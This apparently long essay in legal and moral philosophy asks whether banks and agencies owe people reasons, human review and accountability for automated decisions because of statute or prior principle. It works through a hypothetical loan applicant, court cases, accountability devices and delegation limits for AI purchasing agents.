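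But a duty that rests only on a practice ends when the practice does. If every bank stopped giving reasons and customers stopped expecting them, the banks would have abolished the duty by ignoring it together. That seems wrong if the duty protects people from banks. Hart later accepted that his theory explains conventional rules but not morality in general, so the theory leaves room for duties that would survive such a change.

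### Taking the rule away

One way to test the three views is to imagine that the country repeals the January statute and ask which complaints remain. If the bank refused Ana because of another woman's defaults, she can still complain that it used false information against her. If it gave her reasons after 33 days, her only remaining complaint is the short wait.

The test also distinguishes ends from means. Suppose the statute required an employee to reconsider every refusal an applicant contested. After the repeal, the bank corrects the same mistakes just as quickly by checking credit records with a second agency. If Ana has no complaint left, she was never owed a review for its own sake.

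The test is easy to misapply, however. Repealing one statute leaves the laws on negligence, discrimination and inaccurate data in place, and a complaint may depend on one of those. People who have had a legal right for years may also feel wronged when they lose it, even if it was never more than a convention. And a complaint can be reasonable even when no one has broken a duty, as when a neighbour never says good morning. The test identifies possible duties, but showing that they bind anyone requires an argument such as Vredenburgh's.

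### Wrongs that courts found without AI rules

Courts condemned Robodebt and SyRI, and allowed Houston's teachers to take their case to trial, without relying on any AI statute. AI regulation therefore didn't create every requirement it now contains. But the judges applied social security legislation, a human rights treaty and a constitution, so a supporter of the creation view can say that these older laws created the duties.

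The creation view cannot as easily explain cases in which judges found a duty that no legislation stated. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a London board demolished a man's partly built house because he had not given it proper notice of the work. The statute allowed demolition and did not mention a hearing, but the court held that the board should have heard him first, because "the justice of the common law will supply the omission of the legislature".

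The judges evidently thought they were recognising a duty that already existed. They might have been wrong, since common-law judges make law as well as apply it. Finnis endorses the view that judicial reasoning normally combines moral principles with rules that somebody laid down. If so, even an honest judgment may not reveal which of them produced the duty. *Cooper* is still good evidence that such a duty can seem binding to people without a statute that imposes it.

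*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) describes the case of Loomis, a defendant who objected that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was opaque and racially biased. The court rejected his constitutional claim because the score had played an insignificant part in the judge's decision. It did not have to decide whether the claim would have succeeded if the score had settled his sentence, so the case doesn't refute the principle view. But counting only the famous victories would exaggerate how readily courts found such wrongs. All these cases also involve public power, and they provide little evidence of what a bank owed its customers.

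### Agreement between jurisdictions

Some legal rules, such as those against theft and violence, occur almost everywhere. Roman jurists called them *ius gentium*, the law of peoples. Finnis explains that they are common because any reasonable person who considers what it takes to live together tolerably well will see the need for them. If rules on automated decisions were similarly widespread, that would be some evidence of a shared principle.

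However, many of these rules have a common origin. Article 22 of the GDPR derives from a 1995 EU directive, which drew on a French statute of 1978, and Britain inherited its version from the EU. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, discuss newer explanation rights in French administrative law and in a draft revision of the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which belong to the same European tradition. Other countries have a commercial reason to imitate the EU, because it lets personal data flow freely to places whose protection it considers adequate.

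Suppose ten jurisdictions require human review, but seven of them adapted their laws from an eighth. Only three of the ten then arrived at the requirement independently. The seven copies are still some evidence, because a legislature usually considers a rule before adopting it and can reject it. They are weaker evidence if the legislature was mainly trying to please a trading partner. Hart similarly distinguishes people who agree because each is independently convinced from people who follow a convention because others do.

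Quebec requires reasons on request even for a refused discount, while Australia requires only general statements in a privacy policy. This pattern of a common concern with different details is what we would expect if each country were specifying a general duty that already existed. It would fit about as well if there were no such duty and legislatures were responding to similar scandals. Even complete disagreement between countries would not disprove a moral principle, since slavery was wrong even when most of the world permitted it.

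### The inheritance argument

The last test compares a machine's decision with the same decision made by a person. If rules on AI created the requirement to give reasons, the bank would owe Ana reasons when its system refused her but not when a loan officer refused her on the same grounds. If it owes her reasons in both cases, the duty probably comes from what the refusal does to her or from her relationship with the bank.

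Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, use this idea to argue that automated decisions inherit duties from human ones. They start from the claim that people often have a legal or moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they don't understand. Where such a right exists whoever decides, an institution must not undermine it by replacing a person with an AI system. The automated process therefore "inherits" the duty to explain. (Strictly speaking, the duty stays with the bank, which must choose a system that allows it to explain its refusals.)

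Everyday cases support the idea that a decision's effect matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. Few people want an explanation when software chooses their route home. But if a doctor phones a patient, tells her she needs heart surgery and hangs up, she has good reason to object even though no machine was involved. In an experiment with 4,250 participants, giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer whether a person or a machine had decided, and sufficiently individual reasons largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. This suggests that people want reasons more than they want a human to decide, but it doesn't show that anyone owes them reasons.

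The argument works without a theory of what makes machines special, but it can only preserve duties that people already had. If a shopkeeper could refuse a discount without saying why, his software can too. If officials gave poor people worse explanations than they gave rich people, an agency that matched the old standard would continue the injustice that De Groot describes.

The inheritance argument also assumes that nothing important changes except who or what decides. Suppose a loan officer who dislikes electricians wrongly refuses ten of them a year, and most get a loan elsewhere. Five lenders then adopt a system with the same bias, and it refuses 2,000 who have nowhere else to go. Under the inheritance argument, each of the 2,000 has the same claim to an explanation as each of the ten. Any stronger claim has to be based on the greater harm, so the argument sets only a minimum.

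### Whether machines face a double standard

Some philosophers think the human standard should also be the maximum for AI. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Loan officers rely on hunches they can't describe, and may invent their reasons afterwards without realising it. The law accepts much of this opacity. Appeal courts, for example, rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

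Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but object to demands to see an AI system's inner workings. When an officer explains a refusal, she says which considerations mattered and doesn't describe her brain. They think explanations of software's decisions should be at the same level, for instance by stating which factors counted and how much. They also think the standard should rise with the stakes, but equally for people and machines. They reject the argument that algorithms need stricter rules because each one can affect millions of people, since a supreme court's ruling can too. They would probably accept a stricter standard for AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

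Their objection therefore barely weakens the inheritance argument, which also supports equal treatment. It counts against people who demand more from a machine than from a human in the same job. Researchers quoted by The Psychologist warn that stricter standards for inscrutable but more accurate algorithms could harm social welfare. The magazine rightly responds that someone must first show that an algorithm is more accurate.

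Uwe Peters rejects the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. Part of the evidence for that claim comes from experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants didn't notice, and sincerely explained a choice they hadn't made. Peters points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that when participants later had to choose between the same faces again, they kept choosing the one they had given reasons for. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the changed opinions lasted at least a week, especially among people who had justified them.

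Peters concludes that stating a reason commits people to acting on it, partly because others will criticise them if they don't. He imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while a second program attributes the system's predictions to age. That explanation will remain false until a programmer corrects it. A person who gave age as her reason might start to rely on age in later cases, which would make her explanation more accurate.

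This reply helps future applicants more than it helps Ana. If an officer refused her on a hunch and then cited her debts, his later consistency does not change why he refused her. The experiments also suggest that giving reasons can entrench a mistake, since participants stuck with choices they had never made. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and says he knows of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

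He compares a single person with a single AI system, and the contrast is weaker for an institution. If Ana's bank writes that it refuses people whose repayments exceed half of what they have left each month, it can check later refusals against that rule and overrule its system when a refusal conflicts with it. The bank would then regulate itself by its stated reasons, even though its model cannot do so.

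Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally transparent, but denies that they should therefore face the same standard. Human opacity is familiar, because people's hidden mental processes are fairly similar and change slowly. Opaque AI systems differ greatly from one another and develop quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. This is a good reason to test unfamiliar systems more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that Ana needs a fuller letter. Hill's stricter standard depends on how unfamiliar the thinking is, so it would apply to a group of people who thought in equally strange ways but not to a simple points system.

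A better reason for sometimes expecting more from machines is that people choose how to build them. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down. Investigators needed to know that the software's designers had let it rely on one sensor. Learning only that the software had treated the plane as climbing too steeply would have helped very little. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that a bank can't hire loan officers whose reasoning it can inspect directly, but it can often choose a readable model that performs almost as well as an opaque one. An institution that could easily have avoided opacity has less of an excuse for it than a person who cannot inspect her own mind.

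### Singling out automated decisions

Karlan and Kugelberg raise a different objection. They argue that supporters of a right to explanation demand, without good reason, more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar areas of policy based on social or natural science. Suppose a water authority uses a complicated statistical model to decide where to build flood defences, and some houses lose much of their value because they are outside the protected area. Few residents could follow the model, but hardly anyone would think each of them has a right to an explanation of it.

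One difference is that the flood model decides about places, while the lending system uses facts about Ana that she can correct. If the authority refused to protect a house because its records gave the wrong floor height, the owner would have much the same claim as Ana. But this difference doesn't separate a human loan officer from a lending system, since both use facts about the applicant that she can correct. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection therefore succeeds against a moral right that covers only automated decisions, but not against a right to reasons for any serious individual decision.

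Legislation can be narrower than the moral duty behind it. A parliament might regulate automated refusals first because their number is growing fast, or because existing law already protects people from careless officials. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, but that doesn't mean human decision-makers owe people nothing.

### Grounds, answers and devices

The principle view is most convincing about warrant. If the bank used another woman's defaults against Ana in December, it wronged her, even though the statute did not yet exist. It would have wronged her just as much if a clerk had mixed up the files. An institution that people can't realistically avoid should not impose a serious loss on someone without grounds that support it, whether or not a law forbids it. But principle doesn't determine exactly how reliable a system must be. A benefits agency might tolerate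 one mistaken refusal in 50 or one in 100, and someone with the authority has to set the limit.

For answerability, the specification view seems best. The bank probably also wronged Ana by telling her nothing, since she needed credit and couldn't tell whether the refusal was a mistake. But nobody could have said exactly what it should have told her, or by when. Accountability in Bovens's full sense also needs a forum, and a law usually has to create one. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) argues similarly for a new statutory right on the ground that transparency and accountability are central to the rule of law. That principle gives Parliament a reason to create a definite right that applicants could enforce.

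This verdict applies only to serious decisions by institutions that people depend on, and to decisions by those who exercise public power. Quebec's legislature seems to have created the duty to explain a refused $10 discount. An instrumentalist would reject the verdict even for serious decisions if answering people did more harm than good.

The creation view is right about most specific devices, such as deadlines, advance notices and opt-outs. Nobody had set a deadline in December, so the bank did not wrong Ana by failing to meet one. Transparency may also belong with these devices, if Muralidharan and Savulescu are right that justifiability serves the purposes of transparency better. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that gives them only the illusion of a remedy. A legislature could replace a useless disclosure with an effective way to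 correct mistakes without depriving people of anything they were owed.

Human review is harder to classify. If it is only a device for correcting mistakes, a country that corrects them equally well by other means wrongs nobody by not requiring it. But if the duties of consideration that Grant and colleagues defend require a person to think about Ana's case, the bank owed her that in December, however accurate its decisions were.

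## How the justification shapes accountability rules

Suppose the parliament in Ana's country rewrites the January statute. Most members want banks to account for automated refusals, but they disagree about why. Some want to help applicants contest refusals, while others just want fewer mistakes. These reasons lead to different clauses on who receives the bank's explanation and whether an applicant can waive the right to it.

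Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, traces calls to regulate algorithms to concerns about dignity, the legitimacy of the reasoning, and practical problems such as error and bias. She argues that no single regulatory approach can address all of them. Similarly, no single accountability rule can address all the grounds for holding delegators to account.

| Ground | Who can demand an account | What triggers the duty | What the account contains | Can the subject waive it? | Does it bind private firms? | When the duty ends |
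|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy | The decision subject | A serious decision by an institution she cannot realistically avoid | The rule, the reason for it, the facts used and how to correct them | Only if she has a real alternative | Yes, if people depend on them | When other means protect her equally well |
| Public legitimacy | The political community, often through a regulator | The use of power to govern | Who authorised the system, its rules, test results, who gains and who loses | No | If they govern or need a public licence | When the power ends (secrecy only narrows the audience) |
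| The delegator's answerability | Anyone harmed in a way the delegator should have guarded against | The harm | Why it delegated, what precautions it took, what it will do now | Yes, for herself, once she knows what happened | Yes | When it has answered, and never merely because software acted |
| Better outcomes | Whoever can use the account to prevent mistakes | Benefits that exceed the costs | Whatever helps people find or prevent mistakes | If she alone bears the risk | Yes | When evidence shows that it does more harm than good |
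| Legal convention alone | Whoever the law names | The event the law names | The items the law lists | If the law allows it | If the law covers them | On repeal |

### One refusal, five rules

A rule based on self-advocacy would require the bank to send Ana a letter of explanation with the refusal even if she didn't ask for one, since she can't judge whether to object until she knows why she was refused. The letter would state the rule behind the refusal, the reason for that rule and the two defaults on her file, and name someone who could correct them. The requirement probably wouldn't cover an application for a store card, because so little depends on it.

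If the justification is public legitimacy, the bank would report to the regulator that licenses it instead of sending Ana a letter. The report would explain who chose the 10% threshold for refusals, how the bank tested the system and which groups it refuses most often. Ana could not waive the report, because the bank would owe it to everyone else as well.

If the rule rested on the delegator's answerability, the duty would begin when something went wrong. The bank refused Ana because of another woman's defaults, so it would have to tell her why it relied on this system, what checks it had made and how it would put things right. It couldn't send her to the supplier, so it would need a contract that gave it access to the supplier's records. If the refusal had been sound, answerability might require nothing, though self-advocacy would still require a letter.

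If accountability rules are justified by better outcomes, what they should require depends partly on what each measure costs. Suppose 27 of the bank's 1,350 refusals rest on mixed-up credit records. Checking every refusal with a second credit agency costs 2 each, or 2,700 in total, and catches 20 of the mistakes, at 135 per mistake. Letters cost 5 each, or 6,750 in total, and lead applicants to catch 4 of the remaining 7, at almost 1,700 per mistake. An instrumentalist would require the checks, since a wrongful refusal surely does more than 135 of harm. She would also require the letters only if a wrongful refusal did more than about 1,700 of harm, or if the letters had other benefits.

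If the requirements are only a legal convention, the bank's lawyers can answer every question about them by reading the statute. If the statute sets a deadline but doesn't mention clarity, a letter that arrives on the last permitted day complies, even if Ana can't understand it.

The differences matter most when people can waive their rights. Suppose the bank offers a slightly lower interest rate to applicants who give up their right to an explanation. Under self-advocacy, the offer is acceptable only if people who need credit could easily borrow elsewhere on ordinary terms. An instrumentalist would also worry about other applicants. If most people took the discount, few would complain, and the bank might never learn that its supplier was mixing up records. Someone who saw the duty as a convention would ask only whether the statute allowed the offer.

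### An agent that spends its user's own money

Ana eventually borrows from another lender and buys the van. She then lets an AI agent order materials for her jobs and pay for them from her business account. One day it spends 180 on cable she can't use. Ana handed over the decision and bears the loss, so she is both delegator and decision subject.

Most of the grounds for requiring warrant and accountability no longer apply. Ana needs no protection from an institution's rules, because she set the rules and can change them at any time. No one is governing anyone else, so the public has no claim to an account. She can't usefully answer to herself either. She may even delegate without warrant. If she lets an untested agent spend her money because she likes its name, she is imprudent but wrongs nobody.

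Better outcomes still matter, but Ana can decide how much trouble they are worth. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an agent may take without asking. In its example, an agent that rebooks business travel may act alone if the new flight is domestic, is in the same cabin and costs at most 200 more. The agent must ask about cases at the boundary, and must either refer anything outside the envelope to a person or leave it alone. Ana could set a limit of 100 for unfamiliar products, which would have held up the cable order until she looked at it. She could also set no limit, since she may waive a protection that exists only for her benefit.

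A payment system with a spending limit has to check its total again at the moment of payment, and also check that nobody has withdrawn its permission since the earlier check. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, test a system with a total cap of 100 that needs human approval for payments above 50. If such a system has already spent 20 and considers two payments of 45, each is below the threshold and fits under the cap, but together they would bring the total to 110. Kurz and colleagues simulated 123 cases in which an up-to-date check blocked a payment. A system that relied on its earlier check released the payment in 23 of them.

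The company that provides Ana's agent may owe her an account. If it undertook to act for her, she is in much the same position as the client of Waldron's estate agent, and can ask what it did with her money and judge the answer by her own standard. A list of purchases would not be enough, because it would not show whether the company had told the agent to prefer sellers that pay it commission. Kurz and colleagues compare two cases in which a bank's system puts the bank's convenience ahead of the customer's. In one, the bank had authorised those priorities. In the other, it had authorised the reverse, but an error changed the instruction before it reached the system. The amount, time and outcome are the same in both cases, so a reviewer needs a record of the authorised instruction to find the mistake.

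Other grounds apply again when the agent affects other people. If it cancels an order after a small supplier has cut the cable to length, the supplier bears the loss from a decision Ana delegated. She has to answer for it and can't blame the software, any more than Air Canada could. If one company's agents did the buying for half the country's electricians, its choice of sellers would start to look like governing. Some legal duties also apply whatever Ana prefers. Payment authentication rules, for example, tie a customer's authorisation to a particular amount and payee.

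### Comparing the devices

Legislators can choose among several accountability mechanisms, which suit different justifications. The two least familiar are a right to a well-calibrated decision, meaning one made by a system that meets quality standards, and a default advocate to contest refusals on people's behalf.

| Device | Ground it serves best | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
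| Individual explanation | Self-advocacy | A checked letter for every refusal | People get information they can't use |
| Human review | Self-advocacy | Skilled staff with enough time | Reviewers defer to the system or add mistakes |
| Right to a well-calibrated decision | Better outcomes | Continual testing, including of refusals | The system is good on average but wrong about this person |
| Independent audit | Public legitimacy and better outcomes | Experts with access to the system | The auditor depends on the firm it audits |
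| Licensing before use | Public legitimacy and better outcomes | A new agency, agreed standards and delay | Large firms gain an advantage, or the licence goes out of date |
| Default advocate | Self-advocacy | Paid advocates | Reviewers face too many sound refusals |
| Decision records and limits on authority | The delegator's answerability | Storage and slower decisions | The firm keeps good records of bad decisions |

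Edwards and Veale's warning that a right can give only the illusion of a remedy applies most directly to individual explanations. They compare the right to an explanation with consent to online data sharing, which once protected people but now mostly means accepting a policy that nobody reads. People can already ask companies for the data held on them, but mainly journalists and insiders use that right effectively. Suppose the bank sends 1,350 letters, 30 people object and it corrects 10 refusals. It could present the other 1,320 applicants as satisfied, although many may not have understood the letter. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights, but they want more attention to how institutions build systems and to bodies that can act for users.

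In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a prominent critic of human review, finds no argument that supports a general right to have a human decide. Supporters of such a right can point to the case of Catherine Taylor. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she was refused federal housing assistance until a conscientious person looked into it. But human decisions can also be worse than automated ones. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who took over had a far lower hit rate.

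Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He would not use machines for decisions with an ethical component. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the proposal more broadly, as a demand for better decisions by humans or machines.

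In a later essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* (Psyche), Huq argues that auditors or an ombudsman should enforce this right, because individual appeals favour people with money and confidence. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 well-off applicants and 100 poor ones. If 60 of the well-off and 15 of the poor appeal, and reviewers correct 40% of the mistakes they see, 76 wrongful refusals remain among the well-off and 94 among the poor. Appeals reduce the errors in both groups but create a disparity between them.

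His evidence against human review is weaker when the system is very bad. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85% of the flags were false. Among the claims that people handled with the system, about 44% of the flags were false. The essay rightly calls this little better than a coin toss, and the two sets of claims may have differed, but a claimant would still much rather have had a person involved.

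A well-calibrated system could also fail Ana. Statisticians call a forecast calibrated if about 30% of the people assigned a 30% risk default. A system could pass that test by assigning 30% to all 1,350 refused applicants, even if 750 of them had a risk of only 8%. Huq's definition is broader, but common industry standards may be low. The essay's demand that designers justify their choices against the best available technology is an improvement. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object instead that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out the rest of a person's life. But they are no more confident in human review, and agree with Green that people often do it badly.

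An independent auditor can notice patterns no single applicant could, such as a district where the bank refuses twice as many applicants as elsewhere, though their finances are the same. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) consider audits effective but expensive, and stress the importance of keeping auditors independent. Privacy seal schemes, which depend on their members' fees, show why independence matters. Edwards and Veale describe how TrustE, one of the largest, had a long history of overlooking members' data breaches or punishing them lightly. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the bank's auditor and collecting the fee itself.

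Audits also measure systems, but Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. Two groups might face the same refusal rate even though only one has other lenders to turn to. Kaminski's proposal to combine individual rights with oversight of whole systems seems right for the bank, because letters and audits reveal different mistakes.

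Licensing would put the burden of proof on the company before anyone gets hurt. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would prohibit the sale of a high-risk system until its provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They think companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. A late ban can also hurt people who depend on a product. Many users of the companion chatbot Replika, for example, were distressed when the Italian data protection authority blocked it. They suggest starting with the largest companies, for instance those whose systems affect more than a million people, and using licence fees to fund the regulator.

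They admit that size is a poor guide to risk, since a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. Guha and colleagues worry that licensing would protect established companies from competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear standards, which could take years to set up. It also looks politically unlikely in the United States. According to Koonin, a June 2026 executive order on sharing advanced models with federal evaluators explicitly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

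Under the "Golden Rule" in Sheehy and Ng's *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, AI may approve benefit claims, but officials decide every refusal. They report that Australia's veterans' affairs department has used this rule successfully. Buijsman's health insurer follows the same principle. Sheehy and Ng also propose a default advocate for people who are refused a benefit. This public body would take up claimants' complaints and, in high-stakes cases such as disability pensions, contest the refusal automatically. If an advocate contested all 200 wrongful refusals in the earlier example, 60 wrongful refusals would remain in each group.

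Expert help can make a large difference. The Australian government told Ms Amato that she owed A$2,700 under Robodebt, but a freedom of information request revealed that the debt was A$1.48. Sheehy and Ng propose paying for advocates with the savings from automation, but those savings may not exist. By their account, Robodebt cost the government about A$565 million more than it recouped. Automatic review also sends reviewers many sound refusals, so they may introduce more errors than they correct.

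Decision records help the delegator answer for its decisions, because a bank can't fully account for a refusal it can't reconstruct. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment with credit data in which a routine update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the old refusal, and the new model's explanation did not account for it. If an outside provider runs the model, this can happen even if the bank changes nothing. The bank could pass a fairness audit and still be unable to show why it refused Ana.

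Han argues that institutions should keep more evidence the more authority they give an agent, and should authorise it again whenever the model or its setup changes materially. Licensing faces the same problem, since a licensed model may be replaced within months. But keeping records doesn't ensure that decisions are good. A system that refuses everybody is perfectly reproducible, and Han found that a consistent credit system can lose the ability to tell applicants apart. Armesto and Kolb similarly point out that an authorised action may follow a bad policy.

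### When the grounds conflict

Guha and colleagues observe that the more concrete a proposal becomes, the more conflicts it exposes. Suppose the bank's opaque system flags 1,350 applicants for refusal, but a simple rule that staff could state in a letter supports refusing only 1,150 of them. Self-advocacy counts against refusing the other 200, because the bank can't give them a true and usable reason, but accuracy counts in favour of refusing them if they are poor risks.

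The choice is easier once it is clear who would bear the loss. Suppose the bank lends to the 200 and a quarter of them default. With a gain of 100 on a good loan and a loss of 900 on a bad one, it loses an average of 150 on each, or 30,000 overall. That is about 4% of the 765,000 it would otherwise earn, or roughly 3.40 for each of its 8,850 loans. In return, 150 people get loans that they will repay. A legislature could reasonably impose that cost on the bank. It would have more reason to hesitate in medicine, where a less accurate system might miss illnesses and so harm the patients themselves.

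When a person reviews the AI's decisions, what the bank owes Ana can conflict with getting better outcomes. The bank may owe her a person's consideration even if reviewers make more mistakes than they correct. One compromise is to let reviewers reverse refusals but not approvals, so that review never leaves an applicant worse off and the bank bears the losses from bad reversals. This would not work for the bank's business fund, where the number of awards is fixed.

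Public oversight can also conflict with privacy. To check for the kind of discrimination that Behm's father complained of, an auditor would need to know which applicants have bipolar disorder. The bank doesn't need that information to lend, and applicants may have good reason to keep it private. The auditor could ask a sample of applicants and withhold their answers from the bank, although people who agree to answer may differ from those who don't.

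### Drafting and repeal

On the creation view, the bank owes only what the statute requires, so the statute's drafters must try to anticipate every case, and they usually miss some. Edwards and Veale note that the GDPR covers only decisions that use personal data. If a self-driving car killed a pedestrian on the basis of traffic and road data alone, the regulation's rights to information would not apply. French law covers decisions that software merely supports, but only if a public authority makes them.

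Someone who holds the specification view can state the general duty first, for instance that a lender refusing credit must give the applicant an account she can use to check and contest the refusal. The statute would then set a deadline and list the minimum contents of the account, adding that the list is not exhaustive. If the bank later started using a kind of data that nobody had thought to list, it would still have to tell Ana.

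Under a general duty, a bank can't know in advance exactly what a usable account requires, so it would be unfair to fine it for a reasonable guess. The statute could therefore fine banks for omitting listed items and use the general duty for remedies. A bank whose letter contained every listed item but made no sense would pay no fine, but it would have to explain itself again and reopen the application. This would make box-ticking less attractive. On the creation view, the same letter complies fully, and objections to it are reasons to lengthen the list.

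Sometimes the best rule doesn't mention AI. Guha and colleagues argue that reforms outside AI regulation may better address some of the harms people attribute to AI. For example, if credit agencies merge the records of people with the same name, a rule on how they match records would protect both Ana and applicants whom loan officers refuse.

Governments also repeal rules. Koonin describes an American administration that has rescinded AI safety requirements and sought to pre-empt state regulation. If Ana's country repeals its statute, the bank may, on the creation view, stop sending letters the next day. On the specification view, it may drop the one-month deadline but still owes applicants a usable answer, even if nobody can make it give one. A legislature that accepts the specification view should ask which ground each clause serves before repealing it. It could drop a device that other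 means have made unnecessary, but if it abolishes the only forum in which Ana can demand an answer, it should provide another forum.

Some decisions fall under no rule. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a country with no law on automated lending. If the requirements are only conventions, the bank may refuse applicants there without giving reasons. If they rest on a general duty, the bank must still give reasons, but it has to work out the details itself, and the letters it already sends at home are the obvious place to start. It could change the form, perhaps by telephoning applicants who have trouble reading, but it can hardly say that giving reasons is impracticable when it already gives them to thousands of people elsewhere.
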